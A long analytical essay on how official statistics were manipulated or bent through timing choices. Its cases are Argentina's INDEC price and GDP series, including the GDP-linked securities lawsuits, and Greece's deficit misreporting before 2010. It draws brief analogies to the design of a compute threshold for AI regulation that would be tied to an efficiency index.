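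Inflation-linked bonds still needed a monthly index, so on 12 January the finance ministry tied the coefficient that adjusts them to the city of Buenos Aires's price index, according to a later resolution in the Boletín Oficial. Bevacqua told the public to use that index or San Luis province's until INDEC had a reliable figure, because both offices had published regularly with known methods. The parallel indices had earlier helped expose the false official rate.

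Bevacqua thought two years would be a reasonable time to build a new index but promised one within the year. INDEC planned its first release for June 2016, using prices from April and May. Todesca announced that there would be no figures for the first quarter and so no annual rate for 2016. In that quarter, the devaluation of the peso, the end of some export taxes and higher utility charges were feeding into prices, as Notife's *El Indec presentará en junio el IPC* (2016) noted. The gap spared Macri's government an official national figure for price rises that its own first measures had helped to cause, though the city's index did cover them.

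In August the IMF (2016) accepted the revised GDP series and praised INDEC's openness, but wanted to see how the new price index performed. On 9 November it lifted the censure.

### What did the work

Outside pressure alone had brought a partial repair. In the almost three years between the censure and the change of government, Argentina produced an index that reported far more inflation than the old one but that few outsiders trusted. The IMF lifted the censure within eleven months of the new government taking office. In the IMF (2016) press release, managing director Christine Lagarde credited the "extraordinary efforts" of the new administration. A lender's praise for a friendly new government is weak evidence of what caused the recovery, but the timing also supports her explanation.

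The new leaders and the methods they published arrived together, so their effects on the index's recovery can't be separated. But the 2014 index suggests that describing a method at a press conference isn't enough when the data needed to check it are withheld. Besides making threats, the IMF provided a written standard, a timetable and technical help, all of which were in place when a government that wanted to use them took office.

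The index recovered without a new law. INDEC still operated under its 1968 statute, which kept it inside the finance ministry. In October 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that Argentina had applied to join, concluded that INDEC lacked legal autonomy and was exposed to executive interference. Macri's government quoted this finding when it sent Congress a bill in November 2019, two weeks before leaving office. According to the accompanying message, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Mensaje N° 204/19* (2019), INDEC's independence over the previous four years had been "total and absolute", and the bill would make it permanent by turning INDEC into a self-governing body with clear rules for appointing and removing its chief.

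According to the same message, President Fernández de Kirchner's 2009 council of outside academics had to review the price index with particular attention to a US commission that had found American inflation *overstated*. The OECD thought the apparent aim was to steer the professors toward methods that would lower a rate officials were already falsifying.

There is no sign that Congress ever passed the bill. A text before the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, in March 2026 repeats passages of the bill almost word for word, which would be pointless if the bill were already law. INDEC's recovery therefore depended on each government choosing not to interfere.

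### A basket from 2004

Marco Lavagna, who had run Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, since 2019 under presidents Alberto Fernández, a Peronist, and Javier Milei, a libertarian, resigned on 2 February 2026. INDEC was due to publish its first inflation figure based on an updated basket of goods and services eight days later. Lavagna gave no reason, but within hours the economy minister, Luis Caputo, said Lavagna had left over a disagreement with Milei, according to El País' *Renuncia el jefe de estadísticas de Argentina por las trabas de Milei* (2026). Caputo said INDEC would keep the old basket until the fall in inflation was "consolidated".

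The existing index takes its weights from a survey of household spending in 2004–05. (That makes them older than the weights in the distrusted index of 2014.) The new one would have used a survey from 2017–18, in which households spent more of their money on services and less on goods. Inflation is the weighted average of the price changes in each category:

$$\pi = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a category's share of spending and $\pi_i$ its price change. Suppose that service prices rise by 4% in a month and goods prices by 1.5%. From these same correct prices, inflation is 2.25% if services have a weight of 30% and 2.5% if they have a weight of 40%.

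Argentina had been in that situation for two years. Milei's predecessors had heavily subsidised electricity, gas, water and transport, and those prices had since risen much faster than food or clothing. In April 2025 the National University of La Pampa warned that the old weights understated inflation for this reason (UNLPam, 2025). That month the government agreed with the IMF to update them.

Caputo said there was no need to change the index now because the result was "practically the same", but in that case publishing the new one would have done no harm. Officials also argued that it wasn't methodologically serious to change the measure in the middle of a disinflation. A better version of that argument is that many Argentines, after the manipulation of 2007–2015, would have attributed any fall in the rate to the new basket. The government would then have got no benefit from a real success.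 The usual remedy is to publish both series side by side for a while. People suggested this to Caputo online, according to El Cronista's *Polémica por la inflación del INDEC* (2026), but INDEC has not done it.

Critics' simpler explanation was that the new basket would have shown higher inflation than the government wanted. MDZ's *El FMI cruzó los datos de inflación del INDEC* attributed much the same account to unnamed official sources. Consultancies can check the claim by applying the 2017–18 weights to INDEC's published prices.

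| Period | Official index | With the 2017–18 basket | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2.9% | 2.7% | Empiria |
| Year to January 2026 | 32.4% | 33.0% | Empiria |
| October 2026 | 2.2% | 2.4% | Equilibra |
| January–October 2026 | 26.3% | 28.1% | Equilibra |
| From December 2023, as of August 2026 | 328.8% | 344.3% | Qualy |

In January, the updated index that the government had shelved would have shown lower inflation than the official one, because food prices rose most that month and food has a smaller weight in the new basket. Two other economists, including Kiguel, also estimated January inflation at 2.7% with the new basket, according to El Cronista (2026). Over every longer period in the table, the updated index shows higher inflation, as the critics said. Qualy's estimate, reported in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*,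 implies that prices are about 3.6% higher than the official index shows, measured from December 2023. That gap is small compared with the error in the falsified index, which had reached 65% by early 2012.

The rest of the evidence from February is mixed too. INDEC published January inflation of 2.9%, above Caputo's forecast of about 2.5% and most private forecasts. An institute doing the minister's bidding would be unlikely to publish that figure. Lavagna's successor, Pedro Lines, was a career technician at INDEC, and by Caputo's account he asked for the approval of all its directors before he accepted. But Caputo also revealed, while arguing with a radio host, that Lavagna and Lines had told him how the shelved index compared with the current one for January, a week before the official release. Inflation-linked bonds and the limits of the peso's trading band against the dollar depend on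 the official figure, so a minister shouldn't have had even a hint of it.

The city of Buenos Aires's index, which already uses the 2017–18 survey, is a poor guide to how the shelved index would behave, though some commentators treat it as a preview. The city's inflation rate was above the national rate in January and well above it in July (Jueguen, 2026, *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*), but below it in October, at 1.9% against 2.2% (El Departamental, 2026, *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2% según el INDEC*). People in the capital also pay different prices from the rest of the country, so comparing the two rates can't isolate the effect of the weights.

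### Waiting for the right moment

The IMF raised the matter again in May 2026. Citing the history of 2007–2015, its staff called the price index outdated and asked Argentina to consider publishing figures with the new weights early, according to El Cronista's *Inflación*. They also asked for a more independent INDEC. Argentina faced no sanction this time, because the staff judged the data adequate for their purposes, and the IMF approved the latest review of Argentina's loan although the promised update hadn't happened. The government repeated that it would publish the updated index once disinflation was "firmly consolidated" and gave no date.

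In September Milei attacked a different set of INDEC figures, which showed that economic activity fell by 2.9% between June and July after seasonal adjustment. He said in an interview that the indicators were "showing any old thing", and he preferred the trend-cycle series, which also smooths out irregular movements, according to Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026). His criticism was partly fair, because statisticians estimate seasonal patterns from past years, and those estimates can be wrong when an economy changes quickly. But INDEC also found activity 1.4% lower than in July of the previous year, and comparing the same month in two years hardly depends on seasonal adjustment. There is no report that INDEC withdrew or altered either figure after the president's attack.

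Two days after the interview, his spokesman, Adrián Ravier, conceded that INDEC's methods needed an "update" but ruled it out because an election year was approaching, as Ámbito's *INDEC* reported. In February the reason for waiting had been that disinflation was not complete. Neither condition has a date on which anyone outside the government could declare it met, and disinflation has moved further from completion, with annual inflation rising from 31.5% in December 2025 to 33.1% in October 2026. INDEC was still using the 2004 basket when it published the October figure on 12 November. The next day Río Negro's *El nuevo IPC habría elevado más la inflación de octubre 2026* (2026) reported Equilibra's higher estimate.

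### Bending an index by leaving it alone

The interference in 2007 had witnesses and eventually led to convictions. In 2026 the government only had to tell INDEC to delay the newer basket. Price collectors kept working as before, the published method stayed the same, and none of the monthly figures was false. But official inflation over ten months was 1.8 points lower than it would have been with the newer basket, so holders of inflation-linked bonds were paid less.

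It is hard to prove whether that was the purpose, because a sincere wish to avoid confusion and a wish for lower figures lead to the same decision. Whoever picks the moment for an update can also usually estimate its effect first. A rule that set the date of each new basket years in advance would take away that choice. One of the bills in the Cámara de Diputados in early 2026 would instead require any instruction from a public authority that might affect INDEC's technical decisions to be in writing, with reasons, and published in the government gazette. Under that rule, Milei's order to wait would have been a public document.

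An AI efficiency index could become outdated in a similar way. Once developers lost interest in the score that the custodian fixed in the base year, few would train small models to reach it. The least compute recorded for reaching that score would then stop falling, even as methods kept improving. A government that wanted to keep the threshold high could do so just by delaying the new tests.

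## Argentina's growth-linked securities: a payment that turned on a rebased series

Argentina's government saved far more by adopting a new base year for its gross domestic product (GDP) series in 2014 than it did by keeping an old base year in 2026. INDEC's new GDP series showed slower growth for 2013 than the old one, and on that basis the government withheld about €1.33 billion from investors whose securities paid out only when official growth was high enough. The investors sued in London and New York.

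### What the securities paid

At the end of 2001 Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt. When it later negotiated with its creditors, it forecast long-run growth of about 3% a year, but some of them thought the country would grow faster and could afford to repay more. As an inducement, the government attached an extra security to the new bonds that would pay if the economy outgrew the forecast. Argentina issued these securities in its debt exchanges of 2005 and 2010, and they run until 2035.

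The terms appear in the judgments of two English courts. Picken (2023), in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, decided the case in the High Court, and Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, gave the lead judgment on appeal. The contract contained a table, the "base case", with a figure for Argentina's real GDP in every year from 2005 to 2034. Real GDP values each year's output at the prices of one fixed year, here 1993, so that inflation doesn't count as growth. Holders received a payment for a given year only if:

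- official real GDP was above the base case for that year;
- official real GDP had grown faster since the year before than the base case had;
- total payments stayed within 48% of the securities' face value.

The holders then shared 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the base case, both converted to current prices. The size of the payment depended on how far GDP had risen above the base case over the years, while the growth condition decided whether there was any payment. In a year when GDP was far above the base case, a tenth of a percentage point of growth could decide whether holders received more than a billion euros.

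### How a false price index could raise the bill

Real growth depends on the inflation figure that statisticians remove from the growth in money value. If $n$ is the growth of output in current prices and $\pi$ is the rise in prices, real growth $g$ is:

$$1 + g = \frac{1 + n}{1 + \pi}$$

If the money value of output rises by 25% and prices by 22%, real growth is 2.5%, too low for a payment in most years. If officials say that prices rose by only 18%, reported real growth is 5.9% and the holders get paid. Understating inflation reduced what the government owed on inflation-linked bonds but could increase what it owed on these securities.

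The effect was smaller than the formula suggests, because INDEC understated inflation less when calculating GDP than in its consumer index. In late 2012, its price measure for GDP rose about twice as fast as that index. The IMF still believed that official GDP was too high. According to Picken, the IMF mainly blamed an outdated method and pointed to much lower estimates by private analysts. The Argentine economist Ariel Coremberg rebuilt the series using INDEC's pre-2007 methods and also concluded that the official figures overstated growth.

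Argentina paid on the securities for 2008, when growth was 6.76% on the series then in use and the base case required 3.30%. The series INDEC published in 2014 put growth that year at 3.10%, which would have fallen short. We can't tell from this how much of the difference came from false prices, because an honest change of base year can produce a gap almost as large. Popplewell cites an earlier pair of series in which growth in 1958 was 2.68% at 1950 prices and 6.10% at 1960 prices.

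According to Picken, Argentina has paid about $10 billion on the securities since 2005. Some of that was for years before the falsification, and some would have been due even on accurate figures. The full sum is still less than half of the $22 billion that Miguel Kiguel thought the false index had cut from the inflation-linked debt, so on these rough numbers the government saved more than it paid.

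### Two ways to apply one clause

Argentina's GDP series needed a new base year. The weights in a GDP series go out of date, as those in a price index do, so international guidance is to change the base year every five to ten years. By 2012 Argentina's was almost 20 years old. The IMF wanted a 2004 base, among other corrections, by the end of March 2014.

INDEC published the rebased figures on 27 March 2014. By that September they showed growth of 2.93% for 2013. INDEC had published the first three quarters of 2013 at 1993 prices but never released a full-year figure on the old series. The economy ministry had set aside money for a payment when it drew up its debt budget in August and September 2013. On 15 December 2014, the day the payment would have fallen due, the government announced that it owed nothing.

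The contract's drafters had foreseen a change of base year. Under what the courts called the Adjustment Provision, the base case for each year was to be multiplied by a fraction:

$$B'_t = B_t \times \frac{Z_t}{Y_t}$$

Here $B_t$ is the table's figure for year $t$, and $Z_t$ and $Y_t$ are real GDP in that year on the new series and at 1993 prices. The investors wanted the fraction recalculated every year. The government calculated it once, for 2012, the last full year on the old series, and applied it to every later year. Using a single fraction raises every figure in the table by the same proportion, so the growth required for 2013 stayed at 3.22%.

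To use the investors' method, the court needed a figure for 2013 GDP at 1993 prices. The investors' expert, Michael Davies, formerly head of economic statistics at Australia's statistics bureau, took the three published quarters and estimated the fourth from INDEC's monthly activity index. His total was 491 billion pesos, 4.91% more than in 2012. Picken accepted the estimate, partly because the monthly index had tracked GDP closely in earlier years.

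| Way of testing 2013 | Real GDP (billion pesos) | Base case (billion pesos) | Growth | Growth required | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old series, 1993 prices | 491 | 373 | 4.91% | 3.22% | Yes |
| New series, new fraction each year | 869 | 659 | 2.93% | 1.26% | Yes |
| New series, one fraction from 2012 | 869 | 672 | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |

The fraction was about 1.80 for 2012 and 1.77 for 2013, because the new series grew more slowly than the old one. Multiplying by a smaller fraction in the second year slows the growth of the base case, which is why the requirement drops to 1.26%. On the investors' method this always cancels out. The condition on the new series is:

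$$\frac{Z_t}{Z_{t-1}} > \frac{B_t}{B_{t-1}} \times \frac{Z_t}{Z_{t-1}} \times \frac{Y_{t-1}}{Y_t}$$

The new-series terms appear on both sides and cancel, leaving $Y_t / Y_{t-1} > B_t / B_{t-1}$, the original condition at 1993 prices. A change of base year could therefore never decide whether holders got paid. With one fixed fraction, the change could decide payment, and it did in 2013. Even on its own method, the government would have owed the money if output in the new series had been about 0.3% higher.

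### The London judgments

Four investment firms holding about 48% of the euro-denominated securities sued in London. The judge, Picken, ruled for them in 2023, mostly because of the contract's wording. The clause adjusted the base case for "each" year using GDP for "such" year. The government's reading required adding a reference to the last year with official data, which the clause did not contain. Picken awarded about €1.33 billion plus interest, €643 million of it for the four claimants.

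The government had a serious economic argument against the investors' method, which ties payments until 2035 to an outdated picture of the economy and could in theory require Argentina to pay during a recession. The government's expert, Eduardo Borensztein, constructed a case in which output fell by 10% on the new series but rose by 3.3% on the old one. Popplewell answered that this gap was almost four times as large as any in the records since 1950. He conceded that the parties could sensibly have chosen the government's method, and that it was better in some respects, but found that they had chosen the investors' method.

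The government's case was also weaker because people close to the securities had reasoned much as the investors did. Borensztein himself had co-written a 2004 paper that recommended ignoring data revisions after a certain point. That year the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments could continue the old series until such contracts expired. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the debt restructuring as finance secretary, said publicly in 2014 that the payment was due.

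Both judges gave weight to the fact that the single fraction would have let the government affect whether it had to pay by choosing when to switch series. In early 2014 officials could see the draft figures on the new series and most of the year on the old one. They could have published 2013 on the old series and started the new one in 2014, which would have made the payment due. Argentina's lawyers replied that English law forbids a party from making such a choice irrationally or for an improper purpose. Popplewell thought this rule reduced the danger but did not remove it, since a government may still pick the more profitable of two reasonable dates.

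Neither court decided whether Argentina had acted in bad faith. The investors had made that claim only as a fallback, and Picken thought it wrong to rule on so serious a charge against a state when he didn't need to. The known facts are mixed. The IMF had demanded the new series and set the deadline, and dropping the old series after a change of base year is standard practice. INDEC's 2016 revisions, made under new management, lowered 2013 growth further, to 2.3%, so the 2.93% figure was probably not artificially low. But the government also knew that it might have to pay, and by the time of the trial it said that it had destroyed the data needed to finish the old series for 2013.

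Argentina had to deposit €310 million before the Court of Appeal would hear its case, according to Mondaq. The court unanimously dismissed the appeal on 12 June 2024. Argentina could then only seek permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case*, and there is no sign that it obtained permission.

### The New York cases

Holders of the dollar securities, which had nearly identical terms under New York law, received no payment for 2013. In January 2020 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed a $61 million claim by the hedge fund Aurelius. Argentina's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, described the ruling as a finding that the country didn't owe the money (*S&C Wins Dismissal of Bondholder Claims Against Argentina*, 2020), but the dismissal was without prejudice, so Aurelius could refile.

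The later rulings were based on procedure. The contract had a "no-action clause", which stopped individual holders from suing unless they first met certain conditions. Bloomberg News' *Argentina Defeats Hedge Fund Suits Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2024) reported that Preska threw out all the cases because the funds hadn't met the clause's five conditions. Six funds had sought $650 million for 2013, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The Second Circuit appeals court agreed that the funds hadn't followed the notice rules and upheld the dismissal on 16 July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Lose Appeal Over Argentine GDP-Linked Securities* (2025) reported. By then, the funds said they had complied.

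According to Sullivan & Cromwell, Preska also dismissed individual holders' claims for the years after 2013 on the same ground, as well as claims for 2014 to 2016 brought by the trustee, the bank that acts for all holders. The same formula and GDP figures led to a large award in London and none in New York, mostly because of rules on who may sue.

### Writing the rule before the figures exist

The London investors won because the adjustment rule dated from 2005, when nobody could tell whether a new base year would raise or lower measured growth in 2013. If the parties had negotiated the rule in 2014, both would have known that about €1.33 billion depended on it, and each would have found sound statistical reasons for the version that favored it financially.

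The clause required a figure for GDP at 1993 prices every year until the securities expired, but no term expressly obliged Argentina to keep compiling it. Picken held that the duty was implied and ordered the government to carry out the clause as the investors read it. The statistical experts on both sides agreed that INDEC could continue the old series. But restarting a series after eight years means estimating data that nobody collected, and the debtor would make the estimates. The contract also let the government choose the date of any switch to a new series. A better clause would have required INDEC to publish both series for several years, archive the underlying data and announce the date of the change before compiling the new figures.

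The same gap could open in a law that ties a compute threshold to an efficiency index. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, and the index stands at 9 after two years of 3x progress. In the third year the custodian adopts new tests, which show progress of only 2.4x a year. Three figures are defensible:

- Keeping the old tests for the third year gives an index of 27 and a threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
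- Using the new tests from the third year on gives 21.6 and 4.6 × 10^24.
- Recalculating all three years with the new tests, as INDEC did when it took its new GDP series back to 2004, gives 13.8 and 7.2 × 10^24.

A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have legal duties under the first two but not the third. If the law refers only to "the index", the custodian and anyone with influence over it can calculate all three before the custodian chooses one.

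## Greece's deficit figures before 2010: how they were misreported

Argentina withheld €1.33 billion from investors because official growth fell a few tenths of a percentage point short of a set figure. Greek governments faced a similar cut-off every year, because the EU limits budget deficits to 3% of GDP. In several years between 1998 and 2007, Greece reported a deficit under the limit when the actual deficit was over it.

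### The 3% limit

A government's deficit is the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue in a year. The EU counts central government, local government and social security funds together. Its treaties limit the deficit to 3% of GDP and government debt to 60%. A country whose deficit goes over the limit can enter the "excessive deficit procedure", in which the Commission and the other governments press it to borrow less. Nicholas Dunbar explained in *Revealed*, a 2003 investigation for the finance magazine Risk, that euro countries that persistently break the limit risk fines of up to 0.5% of GDP.

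Countries also had to meet conditions on deficits and debt to join the euro. Greece joined in 2001 with debt above 100% of GDP, so the condition that mattered for Greece was the deficit.

Twice a year, each member state sends its deficit and debt for the past four years, plus a forecast for the current year, to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office and part of the Commission. Eurostat checks whether the country has followed the EU's accounting rules, asks questions and publishes the past figures. If it has doubts, it adds a public note called a reservation. It doesn't check the forecasts, and Eurostat (2004) pointed out that it had no power to audit the accounts behind the past figures.

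Greece's National Statistical Service sent the figures, and the General Accounting Office, a department of the finance ministry, supplied those for central government. The statistical service wasn't independent of the ministry either.

### The deficits of 1997 to 2003

In early March 2004, Greece reported a deficit of 1.7% of GDP for 2003. A new government took office that month and ordered an audit. By the end of March, according to EU Monitor, the figure was 2.95%, just inside the EU's 3% limit. After Eurostat asked more questions, Greece raised it to 3.2% on 4 May, and the Commission began the excessive deficit procedure on 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)815* (2004). By September the figure was 4.6%. Eurostat then reviewed the earlier years with the Greek authorities and published the results in November.

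| Year | Deficit before the 2004 revisions (% of GDP) | Revised deficit | Debt before the 2004 revisions (% of GDP) | Revised debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 108.2 | 114.0 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 105.8 | 112.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 105.2 | 112.3 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 106.1 | 114.0 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 106.6 | 114.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 104.6 | 112.5 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 102.6 | 109.9 |

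Weapons accounted for at least half of the correction to the deficit in 2000, 2001 and 2002. Under the EU's rules, a government records spending on weapons when the manufacturer delivers them. Earlier payments count as advances, which don't affect the deficit. In 2002, Greek officials told Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries. In 2004, they admitted that the statistical service and the finance ministry had received none since 1997. Most of the spending was therefore left out of the deficit. In 2000, Greece paid €3.2 billion for military equipment but recorded only €0.8 billion as spending. Over the seven years, the omitted spending totaled €8.7 billion.

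The reported figures also left out interest on some government bonds. From 1995 the government agreed with banks, most of which it owned, to postpone interest payments and add them to the debt. Eurostat told Greece in 1997 to count this interest as spending when it was added, and Greek officials promised in 1998 to do so. In September 2004 they admitted they hadn't. This omission alone lowered the reported debt by between 3.4% and 4.9% of GDP in every year of the table.

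Greece qualified for the euro with a 1999 deficit of 1.6%, the figure in the EU's Convergence Report of May 2000, according to *The Greek data crises*. Eurostat later revised the figure to 3.4%, which is 0.4 points over the 3% limit. The revision included a 0.86-point correction for weapons, which Greece could only count in the year it paid for them because it had no delivery data. If, on balance, a little over half of that correction was for weapons that arrived later, the true 1999 deficit would have been under 3%. The 2004 report therefore left a little room to argue that Greece had met the condition. *The Greek data crises* gives a much higher eventual figure for 1999, 5.8%, and concludes that Greece never met it.

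Eurostat attributed the revisions to new data and "a more faithful application" of the rules, a mild description given the broken promises about interest. The new government had a reason to make its predecessor's deficits look large, but Eurostat had been publishing doubts about Greek figures since 2002. In November of that year, a correction added 1.0 point to the 2000 deficit and 1.3 points to the 2001 deficit.

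The Commission threatened legal action but told Greece that it wouldn't have to leave the euro, according to European Sources Online's *Greece given legal warning for gross under-reporting of deficit* (2004). A country already in the euro therefore had much less to fear from its true deficit being revealed than one still applying.

### From 3.7% to 15.4%

Five years later, after another change of government, Greece revised its figures again.

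| Date | Deficit for 2009 (% of GDP) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | Greek forecast |
| 21 October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First result for the full year |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Result that Eurostat accepted without reservation |

The jump from 3.7% to 12.5%, the best-known part of the story, is weak evidence of falsification. Both figures were forecasts, and a government can publish an absurdly optimistic forecast without falsifying any statistic. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributed the change to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions, without saying how much each had added.

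The figures for 2008 are better evidence, because that year had ended before Greece reported them. In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP, and Eurostat accepted it. The figure rose to 5.6% on 2 October and to 7.7% on 21 October, after the election. By November 2010 it was 9.4%, according to investingLive.

Eurostat underestimated the revisions still needed. When it published the 13.6% figure in April 2010, it warned that the 2009 deficit might rise by another 0.3 to 0.5 points and the debt by 5 to 7 points, mainly because of doubts about social security funds, public bodies and currency swaps (Eurostat's press release of that month). The deficit rose by 1.8 points and the debt by 11.7 points, from 115.1% to 126.8% of GDP, according to the New York Times' *Greece Beats Ireland for Worst Deficit in Europe* (2010). In October 2010, while it was still checking Greece's figures,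 Eurostat published those of every other member state.

The Eurogroup (2010), the finance ministers of the euro countries, said the method behind the November figures fully met European standards. Greek prosecutors later pursued Andreas Georgiou, the statistician responsible, over the 15.4% deficit figure.

### What the Commission found in the 2008 figures

The Commission published its report in January 2010, when the latest figure for Greece's 2008 deficit was 7.7% of GDP. Its investigators had examined the €6.3 billion difference between the April and 21 October figures for that year's deficit.

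| Item | Added to the 2008 deficit (€ million) | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital debts | 2,600 | Deliberate omission in earlier reports, then a wrong decision to add €2,500 million |
| State payment to an electricity company's social security fund | 710 | Major doubts about the change |
| Tax revenue | 650 | Probably an estimation error |
| Social security and local government | 600 | Greek explanation insufficient |
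| Interest | 450 | Deliberate |
| Closed extra-budgetary accounts | 300 | Deliberate |
| DEKA, a state company that handled privatisations | 230 | Probably an error |
| State guarantees | 218 | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
| Cancelled swaps | 210 | Deliberate |
| Treasury accounts | 192 | Apparently a question of method, still unclear |
| EU grants | 30 | Deliberate on 2 October, reversed on 21 October |
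| Other | 122 | – |

The accounting office's debt division had calculated the correct interest adjustment, €495 million, by March 2009, but the statistical service received a figure of €45 million. The accounting office's senior staff also held back the correct figures on two other items, and all three errors made the deficit smaller. This pattern makes a dropped digit a less likely explanation for the interest figure.

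One of them concerned swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments. In 2008 the government ended some of its swaps early and received €210 million in lump sums. EU rules don't count this as revenue, so it had to be subtracted. In the March 2009 tables, the accounting office entered the subtraction, then cancelled it with an equal amount of the opposite sign, which is hard to do by accident.

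The other concerned extra-budgetary accounts, which are government bank accounts outside the main budget. The government closed some of them in 2008 and moved the remaining €300 million into the budget, where it counted as revenue even though the money already belonged to the state.

The accounting office told the European Commission that it had sent the right figures and couldn't know how the wrong ones got into the tables. The statistical service then provided the accounting office's e-mails from March 2009, with the wrong figures attached. The Commission concluded that the accounting office had deliberately misreported all three items.

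The statistical service had altered figures too. In the report of 2 October, it reduced an adjustment for EU grants from €1,636 million to €1,450 million, which made the deficit smaller. It said it had new information on grant applications, but the agency handling the grants said those data had never changed.

The largest item was unpaid hospital bills, which were first recorded too low and then too high. A survey showed that hospitals had left about €3.3 billion unpaid between 2005 and 2008. The statistical service recorded only about €2.3 billion, an understatement the Commission called deliberate. After the election, the finance ministry ordered it to add €2.5 billion, all in 2008, which brought the total to €1.5 billion more than the survey had found. Nobody knew the true amount, and the ministry gave no reason for putting the whole addition in one year. The head of the statistical service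 complained to Eurostat of political interference. He said that the accounting office had first given him figures that put the 2008 deficit at 6.7%, and that he then had to send new ones regardless of his objections. The €2.5 billion accounts for the difference between 6.7% and the reported 7.7%.

His complaint was therefore that officials had pushed the figure up. A new government benefits if the deficit for its predecessor's last full year is high, because it takes the blame for less of the debt and any later improvement looks bigger. Greek figures were open to pressure from whichever government was in office.

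The accounting office's three deliberate errors together hid €960 million, or 0.4% of GDP, which was 15% of the total revision to the 2008 deficit. Adding the full €1 billion of omitted hospital bills, some of which belonged to 2006 and 2007, brings the share explained by deliberate misreporting to at most 31%, as far as the Commission could establish it.

Much of the rest came from weak procedure. Officials passed some figures on by telephone, without written records, and no senior official had to sign for them. The accounting office supplied much of the data, but the government had never named it as a statistical authority, so the EU's statistical law didn't bind it. The accounting office and the statistical service gave contradictory accounts of how they had recorded the €710 million payment to the electricity company's fund. The tax error arose because the January and February receipts,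 which count towards the previous year, weren't available by the end of March, and staff overestimated them.

This kind of disorder also made lying easier. If nobody signs for a number, an official can change it with little risk, and the offices involved can later blame each other. The investigators could establish who had sent the wrong figures largely because the e-mails had survived.

### The currency swaps of 2001

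The swaps that Greece cancelled in 2008 are separate from the better-known ones it arranged with the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Greece had borrowed in dollars and yen, and both currencies rose against the euro in 1999 and 2000, which raised its debt in euros. In a currency swap, a government agrees to pay a bank in euros and to receive the dollars or yen it needs to repay its bonds. The contract normally uses the current exchange rate, but Greece's swaps with Goldman Sachs were "off-market", meaning that they used a different rate.

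Suppose, ignoring interest, that Greece owes $1,000 million and a dollar costs €1.10, so its debt is €1,100 million. It signs a swap with a bank at an old rate of €0.95 to the dollar, agreeing to pay €950 million and receive $1,000 million when the swap ends. The EU's rules counted debt covered by a swap at the swap's exchange rate, so the official debt drops to €950 million. To compensate the bank for the €150 million difference, Greece signs a second contract to make extra payments over many years. Greece still owes as much as before, but €150 million of it is now in a contract that the debt statistics leave out.

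The real transactions took place in December 2000 and June 2001. Goldman Sachs says they cut Greece's debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP, and that a long-term interest-rate swap offset the bank's loss. Dunbar, relying on unnamed sources, gave a somewhat different account, in which the bank paid Greece at the start and Greece was to make a large repayment at the end, on swaps covering about $10 billion. In both versions, Greece received money or debt relief early and paid for it later, so the deal worked as a loan. Dunbar's sources put the bank's total charge at about $200 million.

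These swaps came too late to get Greece into the euro, contrary to a common belief, because the Convergence Report had come out seven months before the first transaction. At 1.6 points of GDP, they were also small compared with the rest of the misreporting. Eurostat added 8.1 points to the 2001 debt figure in 2004.

The swaps also seem to have been legal. Goldman Sachs and Dunbar both say they complied with Eurostat's rules at the time. According to Dunbar, statisticians had wanted the rules to count the market value of such contracts as an asset or a liability, but the debt managers of some euro countries objected and won a series of last-minute amendments. The Greek deal resembled an example in Eurostat's own 2002 accounting guide, according to Risk's *Eurostat rules described 'Greek-type' swap*. The equivalent in an AI efficiency index would be developers helping to write the definition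 of training compute and then moving some of their computing outside it.

Eurostat changed the rules in 2008 so that such swaps would appear in the debt, according to FX Markets' *Greek woes focus attention on role of Eurostat*. The change made it harder to defend not disclosing the old swaps. In September 2008 Eurostat asked Greece why its adjustments for swaps were the largest in Europe relative to GDP. The accounting office answered that the state generally avoided non-standard swaps and that the few it had were very small. Greece first declared the 2001 swap in February 2010, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eurostat Wants More Access to EU Gov't Accounts*.

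Eurostat says it knew nothing about the swaps until early 2010. According to Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps*, a Goldman official testified that the bank had told Eurostat about them. The published evidence doesn't settle who is right, but Eurostat could have read about the swaps in Dunbar's article, which had been in print since 2003.

### Why the visits did not stop it

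Between 2004 and 2009 Eurostat visited Greece ten times to check its deficit figures and expressed five reservations, far more than for any other country. Greece and Eurostat agreed on a long list of corrections, and Greece made most of them. The 2008 visits raised the reported 2007 deficit from 2.8% to 3.5%, which took it over the limit.

Eurostat relied on the figures the Greek offices gave it. The European rules assumed that governments would cooperate in good faith, and as the Commission wrote, "Deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation." A visiting statistician could check whether Greece had applied the rules on interest correctly to the €45 million figure, but she would have had to look inside the ministry to learn that the debt division had calculated €495 million. The custodian of an AI index would be in the same position as Eurostat if developers sent it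 only their final compute figures.

Greek officials also gave false or misleading answers. In April 2009, before publishing the 5.0% figure, Eurostat asked about hospital debts and received official documents from the health ministry certifying that the amounts were those the government recognised. It also asked about two state companies into which the government had put €50 million, because payments to loss-making companies count as spending. Greek officials said that both companies were profitable, but admitted in November that neither was.

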